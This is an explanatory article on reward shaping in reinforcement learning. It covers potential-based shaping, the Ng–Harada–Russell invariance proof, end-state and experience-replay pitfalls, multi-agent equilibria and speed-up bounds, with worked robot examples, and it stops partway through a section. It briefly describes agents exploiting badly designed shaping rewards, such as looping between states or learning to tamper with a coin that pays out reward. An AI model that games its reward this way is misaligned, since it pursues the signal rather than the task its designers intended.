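# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning: what it changes, what it assumes about a correct objective, and where it can encode contested values

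## What reward shaping is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds extra rewards during training to help the program learn sooner. For example, a designer who wants a robot to cross a building could reward it only on arrival, or could also give it a small reward for each metre of progress. The extra rewards are used only in training, and success still means arriving.

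A learning agent adapts to all the reward it gets, whatever the designer meant each part to do. Some added rewards speed up learning without changing the best behaviour, but others lead the agent to learn a different task. The best behaviour is defined by the original reward, which someone had to write and may have written badly.

### The terms of reinforcement learning

The learner is the *agent*, and its *environment* is everything it cannot change at will. At each step, the agent is in some *state* s, which describes its situation, and picks an *action* a. The environment then makes a *transition* to a next state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The agent receives a *reward* R(s, a, s′) for the transition, and this reward is always a single number, even if the designer cares about many things. If the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state and action, and not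 on earlier history, the setup is a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model in the field.

What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes immediately, 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 after two steps. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in every state. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return from every state. A problem with finitely many states and actions always has at least one optimal policy and may have several.

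For example, a robot starts at location A. It can stop there for a reward of 5, which ends the run, or move to location B for no reward. From B, it can move to the goal for a reward of 10, which also ends the run, or return to A for no reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Leads to | Reward | Value if the robot acts optimally afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stop | end of run | 5 | 5 |
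| A | go | B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| B | go | goal, end of run | 10 | 10 |
| B | back | A | 0 | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

At A, going on is worth 9 and stopping is worth 5, so the optimal policy is to go on at both A and B. Turning back at B delays the goal by two steps, so it is worth 8.1 instead of 10. A robot that shuttled between A and B forever would earn nothing. The ranking of actions depends on γ as well as the rewards. With γ = 0.4, going on from A would be worth only 4, so the optimal policy would be to stop there.

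### Why sparse reward slows learning

A learner has to find the values in the last column of the table. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of Q for every pair of state and action. After each transition, it moves the estimate for Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimate in the next state.

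Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the robot tries "stop" first. It gets 5, so the estimate for stopping rises above the estimate for going. If the robot always picks the action with the highest estimate, it will stop at A for the rest of training and never find the 10. The usual remedy is to make the robot act at random some of the time. If it chooses evenly between the two actions on one step in ten, it will leave A for B on about one visit in twenty, and it must still pick "go" at B to reach the 10.

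Reaching the goal once is not enough either. On a first run straight from A to the goal, only the estimate for "go" at B improves, because the estimates at B were still zero when the robot left A. The estimate at A can improve only on a later run. Both difficulties grow quickly with distance. In a corridor of twenty places, with only "go" and "stop" available at each, a robot that chooses at random will reach the goal about once in a million runs. After that, this simple form of Q-learning extends the improved estimates back by one place per successful run.

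A reward is sparse when it is zero on nearly every transition, as in the long corridor. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that is rewarded only after it completes a full sequence of reaching, grasping and placing. The review distinguishes sparsity from some related defects. A reward may come late, so that the agent cannot easily tell which action earned it. It may be coarse, giving one score for an entire run without showing which decisions were good. Or it may be a proxy, a measured quantity that only imperfectly represents what the designer wants. Adding reward along the way is a natural way to address sparse, late or coarse reward, but it does not by itself fix a bad proxy.

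### From pigeons to robots

Animal trainers met the same obstacle long before programmers did. A pigeon will rarely peck one particular spot on a wall unprompted, so a trainer who waits for the complete act has almost nothing to reinforce. The American behavioural psychologist B. F. Skinner first fed the bird for turning slightly towards the spot, then only for moving towards it, then only for coming closer, and finally only for touching it with its beak. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, an empirical study of such methods, describes shaping as the differential reinforcement of successive approximations to a target response, and traces the word to Skinner's article "How to Teach Animals". Zoos now use shaping for husbandry, for instance to obtain blood samples from grizzly bears.

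Shaping sometimes fails. Marian and Keller Breland, former students of Skinner, tried to teach a pig to drop a coin into a piggy bank for food, but the pig began rooting the coin into the ground.

Robot builders borrowed the word and the idea in the 1990s. In *Robot Shaping*, Dorigo and Colombetti (1994) used reinforcement learning to "shape" simulated and real robots towards a target behaviour that they had fixed beforehand. The robots learned with a classifier system, a population of if-then rules that a genetic algorithm improves. Dorigo and Colombetti got the best results when both the robot's architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of the target behaviour, and their simulation results carried over smoothly to real robots. In the same year, Maja Matarić trained a foraging robot with successive levels of shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement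 Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had a simulated rider learn first to balance and then to steer towards a goal.

Writers used the word "shaping" loosely in those years, and to some extent they still do. Randløv (2000), in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, applied it to a method that changes the physics of the task rather than the reward. Some writers use it in a sense closer to Skinner's, for any training on a series of increasingly difficult tasks. The mathematical theory concerns a narrower sense, in which shaping means adding reward. It began when Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, that one form of added reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

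### Training on one reward, judging by another

In this narrower sense there are two reward functions. The *task reward*, R, is the original one and defines what counts as success. The *shaping term*, F, is the designer's addition. On every transition the agent receives their sum, the *shaped reward*:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)

The agent trains on R + F, and the designer then judges the resulting policy on R alone. Bahrpeyma describes this as training in a modified decision process, M′ = ⟨S, A, T, R + F, γ⟩, and evaluating in the original, M = ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩, where S and A are the sets of states and actions. Klassen (2016) describes the same two steps in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 proof, and notes that people use the policies on the original problem "with varying results".

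Of the five components, only the reward function differs between M and M′. The robot's corridor has the same places and available moves, and "go" at A still leads to B. But reinforcement learning counts the computation of reward as part of the environment, because the agent cannot alter it at will. In that sense, an agent under shaping learns in a different environment from the one its designer cares about.

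Shaping does not change the learning algorithm. Q-learning, for example, performs the same update with R + F in place of R. A designer can therefore add shaping to almost any algorithm without rewriting the algorithm. This also creates the risk, because the algorithm receives only one number per step and cannot separate the task reward from the shaping reward.

If the designer in the robot example adds a reward of 2 each time the robot moves from A to B, going through B to the goal has a training return of 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, compared with 5 for stopping. Its return under the task reward, which is the return that matters, is still 9. The robot also now gets a reward for its first correct step instead of only for its second. A bonus of this size happens to leave the optimal policy unchanged, but the definition of shaping doesn't guarantee that.

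Bahrpeyma therefore organises the theory around the questions of when a solution to M′ is also a solution to M, and when M′ is easier to solve than M. Researchers have firm answers to the first question under stated conditions. According to the same review, they have made less theoretical progress on the second, mostly for particular constructions.

A shaping term may be fixed before training or change during it. The classical theory covers fixed terms, such as the robot's 2 for reaching B, which is the same on the last run as on the first. Skinner, by contrast, stopped feeding the bird for a slight turn once it turned readily. Bahrpeyma uses "dynamic reward shaping" only for additive terms whose rule changes after learning has begun. A term that takes different values in different states under an unchanging rule does not qualify.

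### Four neighbours

People often group reward shaping with other techniques that aim to give a learner better guidance. Bahrpeyma sorts these techniques by what each does to the task reward, and notes that the classes are the review's own, not standard terms. The sorting is useful because the proofs that optimal policies stay unchanged apply directly only where a designer adds F to an R that remains in place, so any other technique needs its own proof.

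*Reward replacement* trains the agent on a learned or generated substitute for R, as when a model trained on human judgments scores a language model's answers. The robot would receive whatever score the substitute assigned instead of 5 or 10. Because R is no longer in the signal, there is no guarantee that the agent's optimal policy will suit the intended task unless somebody separately shows how the substitute relates to that task.

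*Redistribution* keeps the total return the same but changes when the reward arrives. After a run that reached the goal, a designer might credit the robot with 4.5 for the step to B and 5 for the step to the goal. The return from A is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, but part of it now comes from the first step. Bahrpeyma puts a related method, relabelling, in the same class. Relabelling scores an old run as if the agent had been pursuing a different goal, so a robot that stopped at A gets full reward for the task "stop at A". Relabelling does not generally preserve the original return.

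A designer can also guide the agent without changing any rewards, for example by making the robot try "go" more often while it explores, or by starting some of its early runs at B, one step from the goal. Like shaping, this can help when learning is slow. The agent still trains on R, so the question of whether an added term has distorted the task does not arise in the same form.

The fourth related practice, *writing the task reward* itself, is the simplest and the hardest to distinguish from shaping. A program that learns chess might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and a small extra reward for each piece it captures. If the designer cares only about winning, the capture reward is a shaping term, and one can ask whether it changes the best way to play. If the designer wants lively games and values captures for their own sake, the capture reward is part of the task reward R, and that question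 does not apply. The agent receives the same numbers and learns the same policy in both cases.

So whether a term belongs to the objective, R, or the shaping reward, F, depends on whether the designer accepts it as a measure of performance, and the reward function's code may not show which. The distinction matters little for captured pieces, but it matters more when a designer subtracts a little reward each time a self-driving car brakes hard. That penalty could be a hint about how to drive well, which the designer would leave out at evaluation, or a claim that passengers' comfort is worth some amount of delay.

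## How potential-based shaping keeps the best policy the same

In the 1999 theorem of Ng and colleagues, the designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), the *potential* of that state, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. The shaping term for a move from s to s′ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping of this form is called *potential-based*. The agent earns a bonus for moving to a more promising state and gives it back when it leaves. The theorem says that if F has this form, the shaped reward R + F and the task reward R have the same optimal policies. This property, called *policy invariance*, holds for any potential function, even a bad guess, as long as the γ in the formula is the agent's discount factor.

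The idea predates modern reinforcement learning. According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes updated in March 2025, Porteus established a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

Suppose the designer of the robot from the last section sets Φ(A) = 2, Φ(B) = 6 and Φ(end) = 0, where "end" is the state the robot enters when a run is over, whether it stopped or reached the goal. The discount factor is still 0.9.

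| State | Action | Task reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stop | 5 | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| A | go | 0 | 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 | 3.4 | 9 | 3.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7 |
| B | go | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 6 = −6 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| B | back | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 6 = −4.2 | −4.2 | 8.1 | −4.2 + 0.9 × 7 = 2.1 |

Shaping lowers the values of both actions at A by 2 and of both actions at B by 6. Going on is therefore still better than stopping by 4 at A, and better than turning back by 1.9 at B. The robot gets a bonus of 3.4 for its first correct step, but the −6 on the last step offsets it.

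### The telescoping sum

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over a whole run. If the run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied out, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The potential of s₂ cancels between the second and third brackets in the same way, and so on down the line. A sum that collapses like this is a telescoping sum. After N steps, only the two ends are left:

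γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the run finishes in a state with zero potential, the first term is zero. If the run never finishes, the first term shrinks towards zero because γ is less than 1, as long as the potentials are bounded. Either way, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started.

Every run from a given start therefore loses the same amount, whatever the agent does. A policy's expected return is an average over its possible runs, so it falls by that amount too, even when transitions are random. This keeps the whole ranking of policies the same. Ng and colleagues could also extend the result to near-optimal policies, because a policy whose return was 1 below the best is still 1 below the best. This matters in practice because training rarely ends at an exact optimum.

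The same holds for single actions. In any state s, shaping lowers the value of every action by Φ(s), so the differences between their values stay the same. The shift varies between states (2 at A and 6 at B), but the agent only compares actions available in its current state.

The robot that shuttles between A and B forever gains nothing from looping. It receives a shaping reward of 3.4 on each trip to B and −4.2 on each trip back, so one round trip is worth 3.4 + 0.9 × (−4.2) = −0.38. Each later round trip counts for 0.81 of the one before, so the infinite series sums to −0.38 / (1 − 0.81) = −2. Shaping therefore changes the return from shuttling from 0 to 0 − Φ(A) = −2. Bahrpeyma points out that loops can still earn shaping reward, because single steps in a loop can have large rewards. The theorem only rules out gaining by looping, since the discounted total of the shaping rewards is the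 same for the loop as for any other run from A.

The cancellation depends on the factor γ in the formula. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, lists the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which omits γ, among the forms that do not cancel in a discounted task. Suppose the designer uses that form with potentials ten times as large, Φ(A) = 20 and Φ(B) = 60. The robot gains 40 for moving to B and loses 40 for moving back, but the loss comes a step later and is discounted to 36. Under the shaped reward, shuttling forever returns about 21, going to the goal returns −5 and stopping returns −15, so shuttling becomes the optimal policy. With γ included, shuttling returns −20, going to the goal −11 and stopping −15, so going to the goal is best again.

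When γ = 1, distant terms no longer shrink, so the argument needs an extra condition. Ng and colleagues require that every policy eventually reaches an end state with probability 1, and that no further reward follows. The robot's task would not meet this condition, because the robot can shuttle forever.

So far the reward has been a single number. Mannion, Devlin and Mason (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study the same question for rewards with a separate number for each objective.

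### What the converse rules out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if F does not have the potential-based form, adding it changes the optimal policy for at least one combination of environment and task reward. People often misquote this result. It does not imply that such an F does harm in every task, or in the designer's own task.

For example, no potential function that is zero at the end of a run can produce the last section's bonus of 2 for moving from A to B. Stopping at A carries no bonus, so Φ(A) would have to be 0. Going from B to the goal carries no bonus either, so Φ(B) would also have to be 0, and the move from A to B would then earn no bonus. In the original task, the bonus is harmless because going to the goal has a shaped return of 11, while shuttling between A and B forever has a return of 2 / (1 − 0.81), or about 10.5. But lowering the goal's reward from 10 to 9 makes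 the same bonus harmful. Going to the goal then has a shaped return of 10.1, so the best policy under the shaped reward is to shuttle, even though going to the goal is still best under the task reward.

A designer who knows the environment can safely use other forms of shaping. Grześ notes that if the expected value of F is the same for every state and action, adding F to a task that never ends cannot alter the policy. For example, a designer could give the agent a reward of 1 when a fair coin lands heads and −1 when it lands tails, without changing how the agent should act. But if the agent could tamper with the coin, the same F would teach it to tamper. The term is safe only because of the transition probabilities, which a designer in reinforcement learning usually does not know. Potential-based shaping is safe without that knowledge, and the converse shows that no other added term is.

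The converse covers only added reward. Ng and colleagues mention that multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, a change already familiar from utility theory, is also harmless because it scales the gaps between policies without reordering them. The converse also makes an assumption about which transitions the environment allows. *Reward Shaping* therefore calls it a partial converse and credits Jenner and colleagues with a 2022 version that assumes less. Bahrpeyma likewise concludes that a designer who accepts further restrictions can use a wider class of shaping terms.

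### Shaping as a first guess

The Q-learner in the last section started with every estimate at zero. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect as choosing better starting estimates.

The proof compares two learners that go through the same experiences. The first starts with all its estimates at zero and receives the shaping reward as well as the task reward. The second receives only the task reward, but its estimate for every action in a state s starts at Φ(s). Suppose both learners move their estimates halfway towards each new target, and both go from A to B and then to the goal.

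| Step | Shaped learner's estimate | Error | New estimate | Unshaped learner's estimate | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "go" at A | 0 | 3.4 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 3.4 | 1.7 | 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 | 3.7 |
| "go" at B | 0 | 4 + 0 − 0 = 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 + 0 − 6 = 4 | 8 |

The errors match at each step. The second learner's estimates are higher by Φ(s′) in the new state and by Φ(s) in the old one, so its error contains an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This equals the reward the first learner gets from shaping. Equal errors produce equal updates, so the gap between the two tables stays at 2 for every action at A and 6 for every action at B throughout training.

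Wiewiora shows that the two robots also behave alike if their choice of action depends only on the differences between the estimates in a state. This covers picking the action with the highest estimate, doing so with occasional random moves, and the common "soft-max" rule, which gives higher-valued actions a higher probability. It would not cover a robot that chose each action with probability proportional to its estimate. After the two steps in the table, the shaped learner's estimates at A are 1.7 for going and 0 for stopping, so under this rule it would always go. The unshaped learner's estimates are 3.7 and 2, so it would go about 65% of the time.

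Wiewiora proved the equivalence for Q-learning with a table of estimates, and states that it extends to Sarsa and other temporal-difference methods, which update each estimate using the estimate at the next step. For these learners, the simplest way to get the effect of shaping is to initialize the table with Φ and leave the reward unchanged. The equivalence gives a second reason to believe the 1999 theorem. Under the usual conditions, Q-learning converges to the correct values from any starting point, so a different starting point can change how long learning takes but not the final policy.

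Wiewiora left open the case of continuous states, where there are too many states for a table and the learner has to generalise from one to another. A designer can still compute a potential from details missing from the learner's description of the state, so shaping may offer something there that a starting guess cannot. Bahrpeyma likewise warns against assuming that shaping and a starting guess are equivalent for neural networks. The 1999 theorem does not have this restriction, because it concerns which policies are optimal, not how an algorithm finds them. But it does not guarantee that a neural network will find an optimal policy, with or without shaping.

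### How a run ends

The telescoping sum leaves the term γᴺΦ(s_N), the discounted potential of the state where the run ends. In the robot example this term was zero because the designer had set Φ(end) = 0. If the designer had set Φ(end) = 50 instead, stopping at A would have a shaped return of 5 − 2 + 0.9 × 50 = 48. Going to the goal would have a shaped return of 9 − 2 + 0.81 × 50 = 47.5, because the 50 arrives one step later and is discounted once more, so the robot would learn to stop at A.

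This apparent counterexample to the theorem comes from how people run the training. If the robot stayed in the end state forever and kept receiving the shaping term, it would get 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5 on every further step, and after discounting, those penalties would exactly cancel the 50. Training programs normally stop the run as soon as the robot reaches the end state, so the robot keeps the bonus.

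Grześ gives a clearer example with two end states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with zero potential, the agent gets 100 + 10γ for entering the first and 1,000γ for entering the second. It will prefer the second, despite its lack of task reward, whenever γ is greater than 10/99 (about 0.1), which includes nearly every discount factor in use.

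Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last transition, and the 2017 paper explains why this does not work. A designer could give the same lopsided potentials to the states just before the two ends, and the agent would again be drawn towards the wrong one. Instead, the potential must be zero in whatever state the run stops. The final step then cancels whatever the agent has gained from rising potentials or lost from falling ones.

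The rule also applies when a designer stops every run after a fixed number of steps, a case that is easier to overlook. Suppose a run lasts only one step. Stopping at A earns 5 and moving to B earns 0, so stopping is best. With the original potentials, the shaped rewards are 3 for stopping and 3.4 for moving to B, so the robot learns the wrong action. The designer has to count B's potential as 0 when the run ends there, which lowers the shaped reward for moving to −2. B's potential can still be 6 when a longer run passes through it.

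Adding the same amount to every reward can also change the optimal policy. With 2 extra on each step, the robot earns 20 by shuttling between A and B forever and only 12.8 by going to the goal, because reaching the goal ends the extra reward. A potential of −20 at both A and B also adds 2 for each step between them, but it adds 20 for entering the end state. This makes up for the extra reward the robot loses by stopping, so the optimal policy stays the same.

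Grześ's treatment of end states also explains why shaping can fail to guide a learner that plans, such as R-max. This algorithm builds its own model of the environment and works out the best policy in that model. To encourage exploration, it treats any action it has not tried often enough as if it led to an imaginary state of the highest possible value. Grześ points out that these unknown states act as end states in the model. If their potentials are zero, the shaped and unshaped models have the same optimal policies, so R-max explores exactly as it would without shaping, however informative the potential is. To guide R-max, a designer has to give the unknown states nonzero potentials. Asmuth and colleagues had required such potentials never to fall below a state's true value. Grześ traced this requirement to an error in a formula and showed that the algorithm stays optimistic as long as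 the potentials of unknown states are not negative.

### Potentials that change during training

Many designers would rather revise Φ as they learn more about the task, or have a program estimate it during training, than fix it beforehand as the 1999 theorem requires. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that they can, as long as they take each potential at the time when the agent arrived in the state:

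F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in the old state and t′ is the time it arrived in the new one. The terms cancel as before, because the number the agent receives on entering a state is the same one it gives back on leaving.

Revising the potential carelessly can change the best policy. Suppose the robot moves to B while Φ(B) is 6 and receives a shaped reward of 3.4. The designer then raises Φ(B) to 11 while the robot is still there. If the next step subtracts 11, going to the goal has a shaped return of 3.4 + 0.9 × (10 − 11) = 2.5, which is less than the 3 for stopping. To prevent this, the step has to subtract the 6 that applied when the robot arrived, and the new potential of 11 takes effect on the next visit.

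Devlin and Kudenko tested researchers' earlier assumption that an agent could not settle on a policy until its reward function stopped changing. They used potentials that never stopped changing. Their agent had to learn a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, losing 1 point per step and gaining 100 at the goal. In one version, each state the agent entered got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the potential was a random number between 0 and the distance to the goal, so it tended to draw the agent away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 runs each, the agents learned the 41-step route in both versions, though they took longer than agents without shaping. The experiment confirms that shaping can leave the optimal policy unchanged and still slow learning when the potential is unhelpful.

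Wiewiora's equivalence does not hold when the potential changes during learning. Devlin and Kudenko showed that no choice of starting estimates can reproduce the effect of a changing potential, because the designer would have to set those estimates before knowing how the potential will change.

Bahrpeyma reads the 2012 result more narrowly than its formula might suggest. On this reading, the result applies directly when the potential follows a schedule or depends on information that the agent's state can include. A potential computed from the learner's own estimates is harder to handle, because those estimates are not part of the original task. One can prove invariance for a larger process whose state includes the contents of the learner, but in Bahrpeyma's view that does not establish that the optimal policies of the original task are unchanged.

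*Experience replay* creates another problem. Many modern learners store their past transitions and train on them repeatedly, often long after the potentials have changed. Suppose the robot's stored transitions date from when Φ(A) was 2 and Φ(B) was 6, and the potentials have since risen to 4 and 10. A program might keep the old potential for the state the robot left but look up the new one for the state it entered. The stored move from A to B then earns 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and the move back earns 0.9 × 4 − 6 = −2.4. Shuttling forever now has a shaped return of about 25, compared with 10.6 for going to the goal. A robot that learned from these records would learn to shuttle, even though the shaping formula looks right in the code.

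The program could instead recompute both terms with the current potentials. The move from A to B would earn 5, the move back would earn −6.4, and shuttling forever would earn −4, which is −Φ(A), as it should be. Bahrpeyma accepts this as ordinary potential-based shaping as long as the potentials do not change. Each later revision gives the learner a new shaped problem with the same optimal policies but different values to learn. The theorem does not settle whether the learner can keep up with these changes.

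### Several agents at once

When several agents learn in the same environment, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual standard is then a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria because, when the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary one-agent problem, and shaping leaves the ranking of its policies, and so its best reply, unchanged.

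Devlin and Kudenko proved this in 2011 for agents that share a potential function. Lu and colleagues independently proved it the same year for agents that may each have their own, along with a converse. The 2012 paper extended the result to potentials that change over time.

The guarantee is weaker for several agents than for one, because a game can have several equilibria and some are better than others. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe path, which earns 5, and a risky path, where the agents earn 10 if they then pick the same action and lose 10 if they pick different ones. Taking the safe path is an equilibrium, and so is taking the risky path and picking the same action. Taking the risky path and picking different actions is not an equilibrium, because the first agent could do better by switching to the safe path.

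Without shaping, the agents learned the best joint policy less than 10% of the time. With random potentials they learned it more often, even when the potentials favoured the state where they lose 10, and they never settled on the losing outcome. Shaping changed how the agents explored, and therefore which equilibrium they reached. The change improved the results in this game, but the proof doesn't guarantee an improvement, and in another game shaping could lead the agents to a worse equilibrium than they would reach without it.

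The rule about end states applies here too. Grześ took a version of the same game, stopped it after two steps and gave the losing state a large potential. Because the run ended there, no later step cancelled the bonus, and losing the 10 became a new equilibrium of the shaped game.

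## How shaping speeds up learning

Bahrpeyma stresses that the invariance theorem does not prove that shaping helps. When shaping does help, it does so by giving the agent useful feedback sooner after each action and by leading it toward promising states before it has found any reward there.

### Earlier credit and better exploration

*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which actions led to a delayed reward. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) explain that delay makes this hard because the reward becomes weaker evidence about an action with each further decision between the two.

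The robot's first reward at A is misleading, because stopping earns 5 immediately while going on earns 10 only after a second decision. With the last section's potentials of 2 at A and 6 at B, stopping immediately earns 3 and going on immediately earns 3.4, so the right action now has the higher first reward.

The effect on exploration is easier to see in the corridor of twenty places, where the robot can only "go" or "stop". Suppose the reward is 0 for stopping and 10 for reaching the goal. Without shaping, every failed run gives a reward of 0, so the robot learns nothing from failing, and it almost never reaches the goal by chance. Now suppose the designer gives each place a potential equal to its optimal value, which rises from 1.35 at the first place to 10 at the last. The shaped reward for stopping is then minus the potential of the place where the robot stopped, while the shaped reward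 for going on is 0. A learner that starts with estimates of zero and always picks the action with the highest estimate will stop at most once at each place, so it reaches the goal by its 21st run.

### The best potential is the solution itself

The same choice of potential works for the original robot task. The designer sets Φ(A) = 9 and Φ(B) = 10, which are the optimal values at A and B. The table also shows a bad potential, which keeps Φ(A) = 9 but sets Φ(B) = 0.

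| State | Action | Task reward | Shaped reward if Φ(B) = 10 | Shaped reward if Φ(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stop | 5 | 5 + 0 − 9 = −4 | 5 + 0 − 9 = −4 |
| A | go | 0 | 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 9 = −9 |
| B | go | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 |
| B | back | 0 | 0 + 8.1 − 10 = −1.9 | 0 + 8.1 − 0 = 8.1 |

With the optimal values as potentials, each right action earns exactly 0 and each wrong one earns less. A robot that looks only one step ahead acts perfectly. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, prove that this holds in general. If V\*(s) is the optimal value of a state and Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards, the expected shaped reward is

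R′(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

V\*(s) is the largest of the action values in that state, so the difference is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The agent no longer has to account for the possibility that a bad reward now will lead to a better one later. When transitions are random, an optimal action earns zero only on average, so a single reward can still be a misleading sign of whether the action was optimal.

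But a designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train the agent, since in the robot's task those values already determine the best action in each state. In practice, designers guess at the values, and shaping gives the agent the existing knowledge behind the guess. A good guess requires some view of good behaviour, even one as simple as "further along the corridor is better".

That knowledge can come from related tasks. Zou and colleagues trained a neural network on CartPole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, using many different pole lengths. For 40 new pole lengths, they used the network's value estimates as a potential and kept adjusting the estimates during learning. The typical agent reached the maximum score after 4 updates, compared with 8 for agents that started from the same network but got no shaping reward.

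### A misleading potential

The bad potential in the table doesn't change the optimal policy, but the first rewards at A are −4 for stopping and −9 for going on, so stopping looks better at first.

Suppose the robot starts with estimates of zero, moves each estimate halfway towards its target and always picks the action with the highest estimate. The first time it leaves A, its estimate for "go" falls to −4.5. Its estimate for "stop" falls to −2 on the first try and then approaches −4 from above. The robot therefore stops at A for the rest of training, whichever action it tried first. If it acts at random on one step in ten, as in the first section, it usually needs two more trips to B before "go" overtakes "stop". It makes such a trip on about one visit in twenty, so this takes about forty runs. With the ideal potential, a robot that never acts at random takes each wrong action at most once.

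Wiewiora draws a similar warning from the equivalence between potentials and starting estimates. In tasks where the agent must reach a goal, a learner whose estimates start below the optimal values may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to first find the goal. If the environment is deterministic and the estimates start too high, the time is only polynomial, because each action turns out worse than estimated and the agent then tries another. High potentials are therefore safer for a designer who knows little about the task, though they cause more exploration than a well-informed designer would need.

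### What researchers have proved about the speed-up

Laud and DeJong measure the delay in feedback by the *reward horizon*, the number of steps an agent must look ahead, from any state on the optimal path, to identify the best action reliably. The robot's task has a reward horizon of 2, because at A stopping looks better than going on unless the robot looks two steps ahead. Both the rough potential (2 and 6) and the ideal one (9 and 10) shorten the horizon to 1.

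Their learning algorithm works through the states that the best policy visits. In each state, it tries every plan as long as the horizon, repeats each plan many times and keeps the first action of the plan with the best average. With two actions and no randomness in the environment, a horizon of 3 allows 8 plans and a horizon of 20 allows up to about a million. The learning time therefore grows exponentially with the horizon. It grows less than quadratically with the size of the *critical region*, the set of states a near-optimal policy is likely to visit, and does not depend on the total number of states. A large environment can thus be easy to learn if the useful part is small and feedback there comes quickly.

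Noisy feedback can slow learning even when the horizon is short. The number of trials needed to tell two plans apart is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between their average returns. At A, the one-step gap between the two actions is 0.4 with the rough potential and 4 with the ideal potential. If the rewards were equally noisy in both cases, the robot would need a hundred times as many trials with the rough potential. Laud and DeJong proved their bound for an algorithm they designed for the purpose, because standard algorithms are hard to analyse in these terms. Their evidence that ordinary Q-learning also benefits from a shorter horizon comes from a brief experiment.

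*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) modifies UCBVI, an algorithm that adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. The bonus makes the agent explore thoroughly, but it may have to visit every state. The modified algorithm is given a guess at each state's optimal value and a factor β large enough that the true optimal value never exceeds β times the guess. β times the guess is therefore a ceiling on the state's value. The algorithm reduces the exploration bonus where the guesses are low and lowers any estimate above the ceiling to the ceiling.

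With the ceilings, the agent can skip whole regions. Suppose a maze has a junction with a true value of 9, and the ceilings imply that turning left there can be worth at most 3. After a few tries the agent stops turning left, and it never searches the rooms behind that turn. Gupta and colleagues express the gain in terms of *regret*, the total return the agent loses by acting suboptimally while it learns. In the standard bound, the main term grows with the square root of the number of states. With shaping, only the states that the ceilings cannot rule out count towards this term, so ruling out three quarters of the states roughly halves the term. A second term covers the return lost while the agent finds out which states to skip, and it grows much more slowly as training continues.

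In simulations by Gupta and colleagues, the benefit depended on the maze. Shaping helped a great deal in a double corridor, where the agent started in the middle with the goal on one side and many useless states on the other. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. They made their guesses by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, so even the imperfect guesses contained much of the solution. They also applied the shaping through bonuses and ceilings instead of the formula γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the bound does not directly apply to potential-based shaping.

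### Why the level of the potential matters

Adding the same number to the potential of every ordinary state does not change which states the designer prefers. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this shift can still determine whether the agent learns within a realistic training time. This happens because the agent compares each shaped reward with its starting estimates.

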